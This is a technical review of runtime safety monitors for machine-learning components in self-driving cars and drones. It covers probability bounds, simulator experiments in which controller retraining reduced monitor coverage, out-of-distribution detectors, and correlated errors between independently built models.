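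If a monitor met these conditions, retraining the network would change only P(A fails), and the evidence about the monitor would remain valid. But that requires a monitor whose perfection can be defined without reference to the network. Whether a box monitor catches every error depends on the network it is attached to, so retraining would also require reassessing the monitor's probability of imperfection.

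The bound is not useful for a learned detector that is already known to miss some cases. One observed miss proves that the detector is imperfect, so P(B is imperfect) is 1, and the bound implies only that the monitored system fails no more often than the network alone.

Retraining the detector until it passes a test would not make the argument sound. Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability of imperfection as the share of comparable development efforts that would produce an imperfect component. For learned OOD detectors that share is probably close to 1, so if a detector misses nothing on a test, it is more likely that the test was easy than that the detector is perfect.

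An engineer could instead claim perfection for a narrower task. Suppose a network errs on 1% of inputs, and a tenth of those errors occur when the camera returns a black frame. Suppose also that a simple brightness check has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect at catching black frames. The bound is then 0.009 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.009001. The brightness check removes almost all the black-frame errors from the bound but leaves the other nine-tenths of the network's errors.

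Another narrow claim is that the monitor's code follows its specification exactly. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 case in which that was not enough. Monitoring software on an Airbus A300 was specified to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, take them as a sign that a data bus had failed, and trigger a reset. During a series of stalls, the aircraft really did roll that fast. The software followed its specification, and the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

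Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong standard for the property a monitor checks, so engineers have to measure how reliably that property indicates the physical event. This is most of the difficulty with OOD detectors. Code that computes the energy score is easy to verify, but it is hard to know how often a high energy means that the network is wrong. The score can be misleading on the same inputs that the network gets wrong, so the model must include the covariance again.

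### A bound that holds for any generator

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a guarantee that holds after any change to the monitored component, even one made by an adversary. That component is a generator, meaning anything that proposes actions, such as a learned driving policy. A verifier uses sensor data to work out a set of states the world might be in, then finds the actions that are safe in all of them. The system carries out the generator's proposal if it is one of these actions, and otherwise switches to a certified fallback.

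The probability that the system ever violates its safety requirement is at most

Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the verifier's set of possible states. Each ε is the chance, at one time step, that the verifier's calculation admits an action that is unsafe in one of those states. If the calculation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero. η is the chance that the design-time safety argument, which includes the fallback, does not hold. If Γ is 0.001, η is 0.0001 and every ε is zero, the bound is 0.0011 for every possible generator. A bad generator triggers the fallback more often, which makes the system less useful.

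The verifier has to certify a whole set of actions, because errors accumulate when it checks proposals one at a time. Suppose a check wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, its errors are independent, and a planner keeps submitting proposals until one passes. The chance of admitting an unsafe action is then 40% after ten unsafe proposals and 92% after 50. Many planners normally retry, so this can happen even when the planner isn't malicious.

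The proof also requires that the generator cannot bypass the verifier and that unverified information from the generator cannot loosen the check. As an example of a violation, Wan and colleagues describe a rule that skips the check when the generator reports high confidence. A monitor based on the maximum softmax probability is similar, since it accepts a prediction because the network is confident. It would accept every prediction from a network that was always confident, so no useful bound on that monitor could hold for every network.

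Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee depends on perception, because when the check is deterministic, all the statistical risk comes from the state estimate. If a car has a learned planner and a separate, well-tested system for locating obstacles, engineers can replace the planner without redoing the safety argument. But if the monitored network is the system that locates obstacles, its output determines the set of possible states. Retraining it changes Γ, and nothing in the theorem implies that the old value still applies.

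A separate perception system does not fully solve this either, because Γ has to hold for every generator, and a new planner may take the car into situations where the perception system performs worse. Wan and colleagues warn that calibrating the state estimate on journeys made with one controller does not by itself provide the required guarantee, and that individually reliable estimates should not be treated as jointly reliable. If a system estimates 13 quantities, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals are correct 51% of the time.

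A second theorem limits what any verifier can do when sensor data are ambiguous. Suppose driving on at full speed is safe if the road is empty and unsafe if there is a pedestrian in the fog. Let α be the chance that the verifier certifies an unsafe action when the pedestrian is there, and β the chance that it refuses to certify driving on when the road is empty. Let δ measure how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 for indistinguishable to 1 for always distinguishable. Then

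α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.1 and the verifier lets the car continue 95% of the time when the road is empty, α is at least 0.85. This is the sensor-level version of the limit on monitors that read identical features. No verifier can resolve the ambiguity from those data, but the car can still be safe if it takes an action that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down.

### A safety layer that uses the network's output

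Engineers usually keep machine-learning outputs out of the safety layer. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which the safety layer can use some of them. Its safety layer finds obstacles with a geometric method that uses lidar and no machine learning. The method is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the car's machine-learning system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

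An earlier design, Perception Simplex, often braked for obstacles in adjacent lanes because its safety layer had no data on where the lanes were. The new design takes the lane boundaries from the machine-learning system. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane and only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane.

Bansal and colleagues allow this because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. They prohibit the safety layer from using anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such as the output of a preprocessing stage, because one fault there could both cause the detector to miss a pedestrian and mislead the safety layer. They also prohibit it from using outputs downstream of the detector, because that would create a feedback loop that their proof does not cover.

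The guarantee applies when obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. To see what happens when both fail, let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault makes the car's plan unsafe by itself, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe plan is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
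- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer.

The formula allows the added risk to be large, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. For example, if f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92.

How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together, which the paper's conditions do not limit. Its definition of independence concerns whether one output feeds into the other. Two outputs computed from the same features would qualify as independent, even if fog made both wrong. In the system Bansal and colleagues tested, a single end-to-end model produces the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. Their condition rules out one way a fault can spread, but the covariance between the two functions' failures could still be large.

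The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work, that obstacles are stationary or moving away, and that the car drives slowly enough to stop in time. Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather, with ten runs per condition. They made the driving model miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time without a safety layer and stopped every time with either one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no collisions, but the car completed its route in one run out of ten with the older safety layer and seven out of ten with the new one.

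So the lane information prevented most of the unnecessary stops. The tests did not measure any loss of safety from using it, because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout. They defend this by comparing it to the usual assumption that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous whatever its safety layer does. That is reasonable for a car that drifts into oncoming traffic, but in the new design a lane error can also cancel a correct obstacle warning, which could not happen in the old one. An engineer who installs a new driving model therefore has to check its lane detection before relying on the safety layer again, even if the lidar method has not changed.

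## A driving simulation in which the controller improves and the monitor stays fixed

A monitor can lose coverage when the network improves, even if the monitor reads nothing the network computes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, using a simulated car whose driving network received progressively more training while its emergency braking system stayed the same. They were testing the shortcut of multiplying each new version's crash rate by the monitor's miss rate from an earlier version.

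The reason for doubting the shortcut was already known. Terrosi and colleagues cite Popov and Strigini's *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, a 2010 paper on systems in which one part does the work and another checks it. But they found no earlier study of how training a network affects its monitor.

### The car, the monitor and the replays

The monitored network is a controller that turns camera images directly into driving commands. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving rewards for good ones. The researchers saved it at five points in its training and named these versions C1 to C5, from least to most trained.

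The monitor contains no machine learning and shares no sensors or activations with the controller. It compares two successive lidar scans to track objects ahead and estimate their relative speed, and brakes hard if the car is too close to stop safely. The controller affects the monitor only by moving the car, which changes what the lidar detects.

Both ran in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Each of 150 starting points had a route through 15 other locations. Combining these routes with four traffic levels and four random seeds gave 2,400 scenarios per controller. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the others doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

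Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, while the researchers recorded its commands. They then replayed the same commands with the monitor active. They did not let the controller drive the route again because one false alarm could slow the car enough that it never met the original hazard.

In the replay, the monitor could raise alerts at any time but could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. At its top speed of 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in that time. Coverage was the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor prevented, so detecting an obstacle but braking too late counted as a miss.

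### A safer controller and a less safe car

C1 crashed almost once per kilometre on its own. C5 crashed about once every 3.4 km in default traffic, although not every controller improved on the one before it, and C3 was worse than C2. The monitor prevented more than half of every controller's crashes, but a smaller share of C5's than of any other's. The table compares C5 with C2, the safest of the earlier controllers.

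| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone crashed 26% less often than C2 alone, but when each was paired with the monitor, C5 crashed 18% more often. The monitored C5 also crashed more often than the monitored C2 at every other traffic level, although in default traffic the difference is small enough to come from rounding in the published figures.

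An engineer who measured coverage with C2 and reused it for C5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The measured average was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

Even so, with the monitor active, C5 crashed less often than C1, C3 or C4 at every traffic level. Replacing C4 with C5 would have made the car safer, although replacing C2 with C5 would have made it less safe. A smaller reversal occurred earlier in training. With twice the pedestrians, C4 crashed 6% less often than C3 without the monitor but 7% more often with it.

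### Which crashes the training removed

With twice the vehicles, C2 would crash 69 times in 100 km without the monitor. The monitor would prevent about 52 of those crashes and leave 17. C5 would crash 51 times, and the monitor would prevent about 31 and leave 20. The extra training therefore removed about 21 crashes that the monitor would have prevented and added about three that it couldn't prevent.

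The first change alone would have left the car with its monitor exactly as safe as before. The result in default traffic was close to that, with crashes that still happened after braking rising from 12 to 12.5 per 100 km. The second change made the car less safe. Terrosi and colleagues illustrate this combination with a diagram in the published version of the paper.

The paper doesn't report which kinds of crash C5 still had, but the monitor's design suggests a possible explanation. The monitor tracks objects in front of the car and can only respond by braking, so it should do well when the car approaches a slower vehicle from behind, and badly when something hits the car from the side or a pedestrian steps out a few metres ahead. If C5 had learned to slow down for the vehicle in front, a larger share of its remaining crashes would be of the kinds the monitor handles badly.

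In terms of Littlewood and Miller's difficulty model, the situations that were hard for the controller increasingly overlapped with those that were hard for the monitor.

Coverage alone can't distinguish a monitor that has become worse from one that has fewer crashes left to prevent. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes separate measures for a monitor's safety benefit, the remaining hazard and the loss of availability. In a loose application of these measures to default traffic, the monitor's benefit fell from 0.38 prevented crashes per kilometre with C2 to 0.17 with C5, while the remaining hazard, which is what matters to pedestrians, hardly changed.

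### How much the numbers can bear

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the number of scenarios allows a rough check. Each controller drove 600 scenarios at each traffic level and could crash at most once per scenario. If every scenario ended in a crash and the scenarios were independent, the fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 when the number of vehicles doubled would be more than five standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

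The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the 18% increase is from about 4% fewer crashes to 45% more. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the car with C5 crashed 13% more often than the car with C2, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. C2 was the safest of the first four controllers, and some of that may have been luck, which would make C5 look worse by comparison.

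All five controllers came from a single training run, so this calculation accounts for chance in the test drives but not in the training. A second run might have produced a controller whose remaining crashes were easier for the monitor to detect. Terrosi and colleagues recommend repeating the training to find out how likely each outcome is.

Earlier figures from the same project look different. In workshop slides with the same title, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2021) reported coverage of 0.75, 0.82, 0.75, 0.77 and 0.74 for five stages of training, so coverage was nearly the same at the last stage as at the first. The slides used a quarter as many scenarios as the later paper, and neither source explains why the results differ.

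The slides nevertheless concluded that the monitor was moving towards random guessing, because another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, fell from 0.68 to 0.28. This isn't convincing, and the 2022 paper was right to rely on coverage, because the calculation counted a prevented crash once per trip but counted false alarms at every time step. Between the first two controllers, coverage rose and the false alarm rate stayed at 0.0029, yet the coefficient halved. The better controller drove for longer before crashing, which gave the monitor more time steps to raise false alarms.

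The controllers were also very immature. Even with the monitor, C5 crashed about once every 8 km in default traffic. For comparison, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) says that matching an average German driver would require fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. An immature controller makes many simple mistakes, which a simple braking system handles well. Training removes these mistakes, so coverage may fall fastest early on. In a mature controller, coverage might already be low and have less far to fall, or it might drop sharply after a particular update. This experiment can't show which is more likely.

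### A monitor that could not cause a crash

The monitor could brake only when a crash was two seconds away, so its mistakes could never make things worse. Terrosi and colleagues designed it this way to show that the shortcut fails even when the monitor's interventions always help.

The monitor's false alarm rate was between 0.004 and 0.010 per time step. At the simulation's ten steps per second, that is one false alert every 10 to 25 seconds on average. A car that braked that often on a real road would be unusable, and the vehicle behind might hit it. A usable monitor would have to be less sensitive, so its coverage would probably be lower than the measured figures.

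Engineers sometimes respond to false alarms by switching the monitor off. The 2021 slides mention a 2018 crash in Arizona in which the car's safety brake had been disabled to make its behaviour less erratic.

Training could also make the car less safe through false alarms. A skilled controller might learn to pass close to other vehicles without hitting them, and a fixed monitor might respond with an emergency stop each time. Terrosi and colleagues left this for later research. In their data, C1 and C5 had about the same false alarm rate in the two conditions with the default number of vehicles, but C5's rate was twice C1's in the two with more vehicles.

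The simulator may overstate how well a braking system works. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that simulated tests often ignore errors in carrying out commands, which makes safety margins look larger than they are, and that long intervals between control updates can hide timing failures. At ten steps per second, a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between updates. These simplifications make the absolute coverage figures doubtful, but it is less clear why they would cause coverage to fall between C2 and C5, since they applied to both.

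### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with mature controllers or several training runs. Strigini has since worked with Popov and others on probability models of road hazards. These models estimate from recorded traffic how often a car has to brake for a hazard, and use assumed failure rates to calculate how often it will crash.

Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that unreliable safety monitors had the largest effect on safety in the paper's models. Very low rates of monitor failure raised the chance of an accident within about 9,000 hours of driving to 80% or more, while with late detection of hazards the chance stayed below 4%. But the analysts chose the monitor's failure rate and varied it separately, so the models can't predict how it would change after retraining. Someone would have to measure the new rate and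 enter it.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also used a simulator, but it tested a monitor on planner faults that the researchers injected, such as driving into a restricted zone. The monitor consistently improved the success rate. Random timing and traffic made the test harder, but the researchers still chose the kinds of fault, whereas in the experiment with C1 to C5 the training determined which faults remained. A monitor that detects most injected faults could still miss most of the errors that a well-trained planner makes.

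*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to control coverage statistically. Its monitor, also tested in CARLA, predicts whether following a proposed path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision, and is designed to flag 90% of unsafe paths. On unseen scenarios, versions without adjustment to local conditions caught 84.3% and 82.4%, and versions that used one threshold for safe and unsafe paths caught 70.9% and 66.7%. Calibration on past examples can make coverage more predictable, but a new planner would propose different unsafe paths, and the 90% target would carry over only if the monitor could recognise those paths equally well.

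The most relevant contrast is *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter for a controller's commands with a proof of safety. The paper tested it in CARLA on three controllers: one trained without obstacles, one trained with obstacles, and one trained with both obstacles and the filter. If a filter prevented every crash, the reversal between C2 and C5 couldn't occur. But the guarantee holds only when its assumptions do. The obstacles were stationary pedestrians, and the paper attributes three collisions to differences between the proof's simple model of vehicle motion and the simulator's physics.

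Its third controller is also relevant to a question Terrosi and colleagues leave open, which is what happens if the monitor takes part in training. If the controller loses reward for every alert, it should learn to avoid the situations the monitor already handles, and coverage could fall faster. If the monitor instead prevents crashes silently, the controller gets less practice at avoiding them and may come to rely on the monitor. Coverage might then stay high, but the controller would be less safe on its own.

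Crash statistics from real vehicles are hard to use for this purpose because they describe the whole car. For example, Popov cites a comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Such a comparison is the right basis for judging whether a car is safe, but it doesn't separate the crashes the controller avoided from those a monitor prevented. Measuring coverage on the road would also require knowing which interventions were necessary, and no one can repeat the same moment with the monitor switched off. A company could approximate this by replaying its recorded interventions in simulation for each software version, as the 2022 experiment did with simulated crashes.

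## Tests of monitors built without the network's activations

The braking monitor in the driving simulation used only lidar, so the controller could influence it only by moving the car. Most monitors that avoid a network's activations share more with the network than this one did. They usually process the same camera images, and developers often fit them to the network's training data or to a record of its mistakes. The table lists the monitors in order, starting with those that share the most with the network.

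| Monitor | Input during operation | What developers take from the network or its training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk predictor | Camera image | The network's measured accuracy, as labels |
| Generative model | Camera image | The training images |
| Pretrained encoder | Camera image | The training images, but only as a reference set |
| Image-property check | Camera image | The range of brightness and similar properties in the training images |
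| Operating-condition check | Position, speed and attitude sensors | Limits that reflect the conditions in the training data |

### A risk predictor trained on the network's errors

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) describe a method, developed mainly at the University of York, that trains a second network to estimate from the image alone how risky it is to rely on the monitored network. They tried it on a classifier that reads German speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy.

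They chose two conditions that could harm the classifier, haze and blur. They applied five levels of each, in every combination, to 4,110 photographs, which produced 25 degraded datasets with 102,750 images in total. They then ran the classifier on each dataset and gave all of its images one label based on the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy of at least 70% meant normal driving, 40% to 70% meant a lower top speed, and less than 40% meant a stop or a handover to a person. Fifteen datasets fell in the top band, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict the label from the image.

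This monitor labelled 92% of test images correctly. Labelling every image "normal" would have scored 60%, because 15 of the 25 datasets had that label. The random split put differently degraded copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets, which may have made the test easier. The only degradations in either set were haze and blur, so the result is little evidence of how the monitor would handle snow or a damaged sign.

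The classifier's errors affect this monitor through the labels, which reflect only 25 accuracy figures, each reduced to one of three bands. If retraining raises the classifier's accuracy on one dataset from 85% to 90%, the label stays the same, but a rise from 65% to 75% should change the label on all 4,110 images in that dataset from "lower speed" to "normal". The old monitor will then slow the car unnecessarily. An engineer can find such changes by running the new classifier on the degraded datasets, without access to its activations.

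Each label describes a whole dataset, which limits what the monitor can catch. On a dataset where the classifier is 70% accurate, the monitor should output "normal" for every image, including the 30% that the classifier misreads. A retrained classifier could also start failing on different signs without changing any of the 25 labels.

Vardal and colleagues suggest reducing false warnings by issuing a warning only after several high-risk images. If 5% of ordinary images were wrongly rated high-risk, and these errors were independent, three in a row would be wrongly rated only 0.0125% of the time. Successive video frames look much alike, however, so the real reduction would be smaller.

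### Generative models of the input

A generative model learns what the training images look like without learning to classify them. A monitor can use it to compute two kinds of score. A likelihood score is the probability (or density, for continuous values) that the model assigns to an image. A reconstruction score measures how well the model restores an image after the monitor has compressed it or added noise.

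Monitors that reject images with low likelihood have a well-known failure. Suppose every familiar image has 100 pixels, each independently white with probability 0.9 and black otherwise. A typical image has about ten black pixels, and an entirely white one turns up only once in about 38,000. Yet a perfect model assigns the white image a likelihood 3.5 billion times that of any particular image with ten black pixels, so the monitor would accept the white image more readily than any other.

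Deep generative models of real photographs can also rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In *DUO*'s tests, a likelihood score for models trained on CIFAR-100 had AUROCs between 0.480 and 0.484 on three unfamiliar datasets, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Reconstruction with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, can also fail because some images are easier to clean up than others. *DUO* proves that, for an ideal denoiser, the average error on unfamiliar images equals the error that a denoiser made for those images would still leave, plus a penalty for using the wrong denoiser. Suppose the denoiser leaves an average error of 10 on familiar images. If the unfamiliar ones are plain, a denoiser made for them might leave an error of 3, and the penalty might add 4. The total is 7, so the monitor scores them as more familiar than the training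 images.

*DUO* therefore adds a measure of sensitivity. Suppose the familiar inputs are the numbers −1 and 1, the unfamiliar input is 0, and the monitor adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best denoiser for the familiar inputs turns a noisy value y into tanh(y), a curve that rises steeply around 0 and flattens towards −1 and 1. Its average squared error is 0.45 for the familiar inputs and 0.39 for 0, so reconstruction error wrongly ranks 0 as more familiar. Sensitivity, measured here by the average slope of the curve, is correctly higher for 0, at 0.61 compared with 0.45 for the familiar inputs.

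For images, the detector shifts a noisy input slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly the features in one intermediate layer of the diffusion model respond. It scales this measure and the reconstruction error using familiar images, then takes their weighted average. The detector uses no network other than the diffusion model, so replacing a classifier would not change its scores.

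The tests used four datasets, each in turn as training data with the other three as unfamiliar images. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Training data | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.872 | 0.986 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.544 | 0.839 | 0.680 |

The overall average of 0.897 was the best of the 13 methods compared, ahead of 0.838 for the runner-up, but performance depended heavily on the training data. A model trained on faces recognised every CIFAR-100 image as unfamiliar, while a model trained on CIFAR-100 could hardly tell that faces were unfamiliar. One plausible reason is that CIFAR-100 covers a hundred varied classes, so a model that can denoise them all can also denoise many other kinds of image. Road camera images are varied too, so the CIFAR-100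 model's weak result is more relevant to driving than the face model's perfect one.

Choosing another generative detector wouldn't reliably solve this. DiffPath, which follows an image's path through the denoising process, reached 0.887 on faces after training on CIFAR-100. After training on house numbers, it scored 0.328 on the same faces, so it usually rated them as more familiar than the house numbers. All these tests measured whether detectors could recognize unfamiliar images, not whether a classifier got those images wrong.

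### Encoders trained on other data

A pretrained encoder turns an image into features it learned from a large, general collection. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built monitors from four such encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They argue that access to a network's internal layers is impractical in driving systems, which is a reason for keeping a monitor separate from the network that is unrelated to retraining.

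The method stores the encoder's features for the driving network's training images, then measures how well a new image's features fit among them. The simplest version averages the stored features and measures the angle between that average and the new image's features. More elaborate versions fit a mixture of bell curves to the stored features, or train another network to estimate how densely they fill each region.

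Keser and colleagues report that these monitors detected unfamiliar scenes better than existing methods. When the monitors filtered the input to networks that label every pixel of a street scene, stricter filtering raised accuracy on the remaining images. So a monitor can find error-prone images without reading the network's activations. However, the method still needs a few unfamiliar images, as well as familiar ones, to set its threshold.

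The encoder was trained on other data, but the network's training set still defines what the monitor treats as familiar. If that set contains mislabelled or badly exposed images from a faulty camera, they will cause the network to handle similar images badly and the monitor to accept them. The monitor is also less independent if the network was itself fine-tuned from DINOv2. Fine-tuning would change the network's features, but both components would have started with the same blind spots.

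### Operating conditions in a flight test

Measurements from other sensors can show whether a network is working in the conditions its designers intended. Torens, Jünger and colleagues tested this at the German Aerospace Center in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), using a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi. A network searched the camera images for mannequins, which represented people on the landing site.

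The operating-condition monitor took position, speed and attitude from a flight controller and terrain height from a stored map, so none of its inputs came from the camera or the network. It permitted flight inside set boundaries at heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. Satellite positioning doesn't give height above the ground directly, so the monitor calculated it by subtracting the terrain height.

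The researchers flew twelve times in October 2022 and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images. Over all the flights, the network found 51% of the people, and 74% of its detections were correct. When the researchers kept only the images within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, those figures rose to 87% and 96%.

That is a large improvement, but it was partly due to the flight plan. Six of the twelve flights deliberately broke a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Flights in normal service would break the limits less often, so the monitor would have fewer failures to prevent. The network also missed 13% of the people within the limits, and a check on height and speed cannot prevent those misses.

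The limits are linked to the network because the researchers based them partly on the available training data. If engineers added images from 70 metres and retrained the network, the old monitor would still reject heights that the new network could handle.

A second monitor checked the camera images for brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the grey levels are) and quantity of edges. On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01, while the lowest value in the comparison flights was 0.1. Any threshold between the two would have separated the blurred images perfectly, though such a severe fault makes for an easy test.

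This result complicates the advice to give a monitor its own sensors, because a monitor with a separate, clean camera would not have noticed the tape. An engineer may therefore want one check that uses the network's camera, to find faults in that camera, and another with its own sensors, to find what the camera cannot capture.

Torens and colleagues did not use independent hardware for the monitor and the network, although they note that certification would require it. They also did not connect the monitors to the autopilot, so the test shows which images a monitor could have rejected but not whether rejecting them would have made a landing safer.

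### Three measures for a combination of monitors

Monitors that use different evidence might catch different errors, but each also adds false alarms. Guerin and colleagues define three measures that separate these effects by comparing the network alone, the network with its monitor, and a hypothetical perfect network.

- *Safety gain* is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
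- *Residual hazard* is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect network.
- *Availability cost* is how much of the system's ability to do its job the monitor takes away.

In the general form, safety gain can be negative, since an unnecessary emergency stop may itself cause an accident. The definitions also allow errors to be weighted by severity, as missing a pedestrian in the road should count more than missing one on the pavement. Dario and colleagues used a simpler version for their runway images, in which an aborted landing carries no risk of its own. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong prediction, residual hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong prediction, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the network's error rate.

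The runway study combined the image-property monitor and the box monitor with an operating-condition monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude. Only the box monitor reads the network. The final column, the error rate among accepted predictions, is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
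| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| Conditions + image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| Conditions + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| Image + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues call them complementary because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The monitors do overlap little, since they would have caught 51% if each caught errors independently of the others.

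But three monitors that rejected images at random would overlap just as little. The combination rejected 41% of all images. Random rejection at that rate would have produced a safety gain of 0.082, and the measured gain was 0.097. Most of the fall in residual hazard came from using the network less often. The remaining predictions were only slightly more reliable than before, and most of that improvement came from the box monitor.

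The operating-condition check helped far less here than in the drone test. The network was wrong on 22% of the images taken outside the permitted approach path and 20% of those taken inside it, even though the researchers had removed the outside images from its training data. Such a check is useful only to the extent that the network performs worse outside the limits than inside them. That difference depends on the network, so retraining can enlarge or remove it without changing any sensor readings.

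The image-property monitor had a similar problem with artificial fog. In medium fog, it rejected 76% of the network's wrong predictions but also 79% of its correct ones. It detected the fog but did not distinguish the images that the fog had made the network get wrong. The network was wrong on 26% of these images, not much more than on clear ones, so most of the predictions the monitor rejected were correct. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate rose to 39%, and the monitor did worse than random rejection, rejecting 16% of wrong predictions and 22% of correct ones.

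### Errors that separately built models share

A second classifier is useful as a monitor only if it errs on different images from the first. Several studies have measured how often ordinary image classifiers err on the same images.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a measure called error consistency, which compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose each classifier errs on 10 of 100 images, and six of those errors are on the same images. They are both wrong on six images and both right on 86, so they agree on 92, while chance would give 82. The error consistency is (92 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.56, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means they err on exactly the same images. As a monitor, the second classifier could expose only four of the first one's ten errors, compared with an expected nine if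 their errors were independent.

The study compared sixteen standard networks trained on ImageNet with human observers. Convolutional networks were more consistent with one another than people were. Networks from the same family were the most alike, but networks from different families were generally very consistent too.

Differences in difficulty between images explain much of this. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) compared 13 versions of a network and found that changing the architecture altered the pattern of errors about as little as random variation in the computer hardware did. Every version classified many of the same images correctly and many of the same images incorrectly. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty of most images was close to 0 or 1, which is the worst case for redundancy. If every image had a difficulty of exactly 0 or 1, a second classifier would be wrong whenever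 the first was, so it would never catch an error.

Different training data appears to help more than a different architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared two architectures trained on ImageNet with two copies of ResNet-50, one of them trained on a version of ImageNet repainted in artistic styles. The two copies' errors were less consistent with each other than the two architectures' errors were. The suggested explanation is that any flexible network will find the same shortcuts in the same data, such as a background that usually accompanies a class. A monitor from another supplier may therefore offer little diversity if both suppliers used the same public dataset.

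Evidence from 2026 on programs written by language models is less closely related to image monitors, but the measurements are more direct. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. For each pair of solutions, they counted the tests that both failed and compared this with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails 5 of 20 tests and another fails 4, one shared failure is expected by chance (5 × 4/20), and three would be 2.5 standard deviations above that.

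Solutions from different models failed together less often than solutions from the same model, but still far more often than independence would predict. When Nogueira and colleagues had groups of solutions vote, groups of three and five achieved only 43% and 44% of the improvement possible with independent failures, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Reading the code also showed that solutions with different patterns of failed tests often contained the same underlying mistake, so counting shared failures can understate how much two programs have in common.

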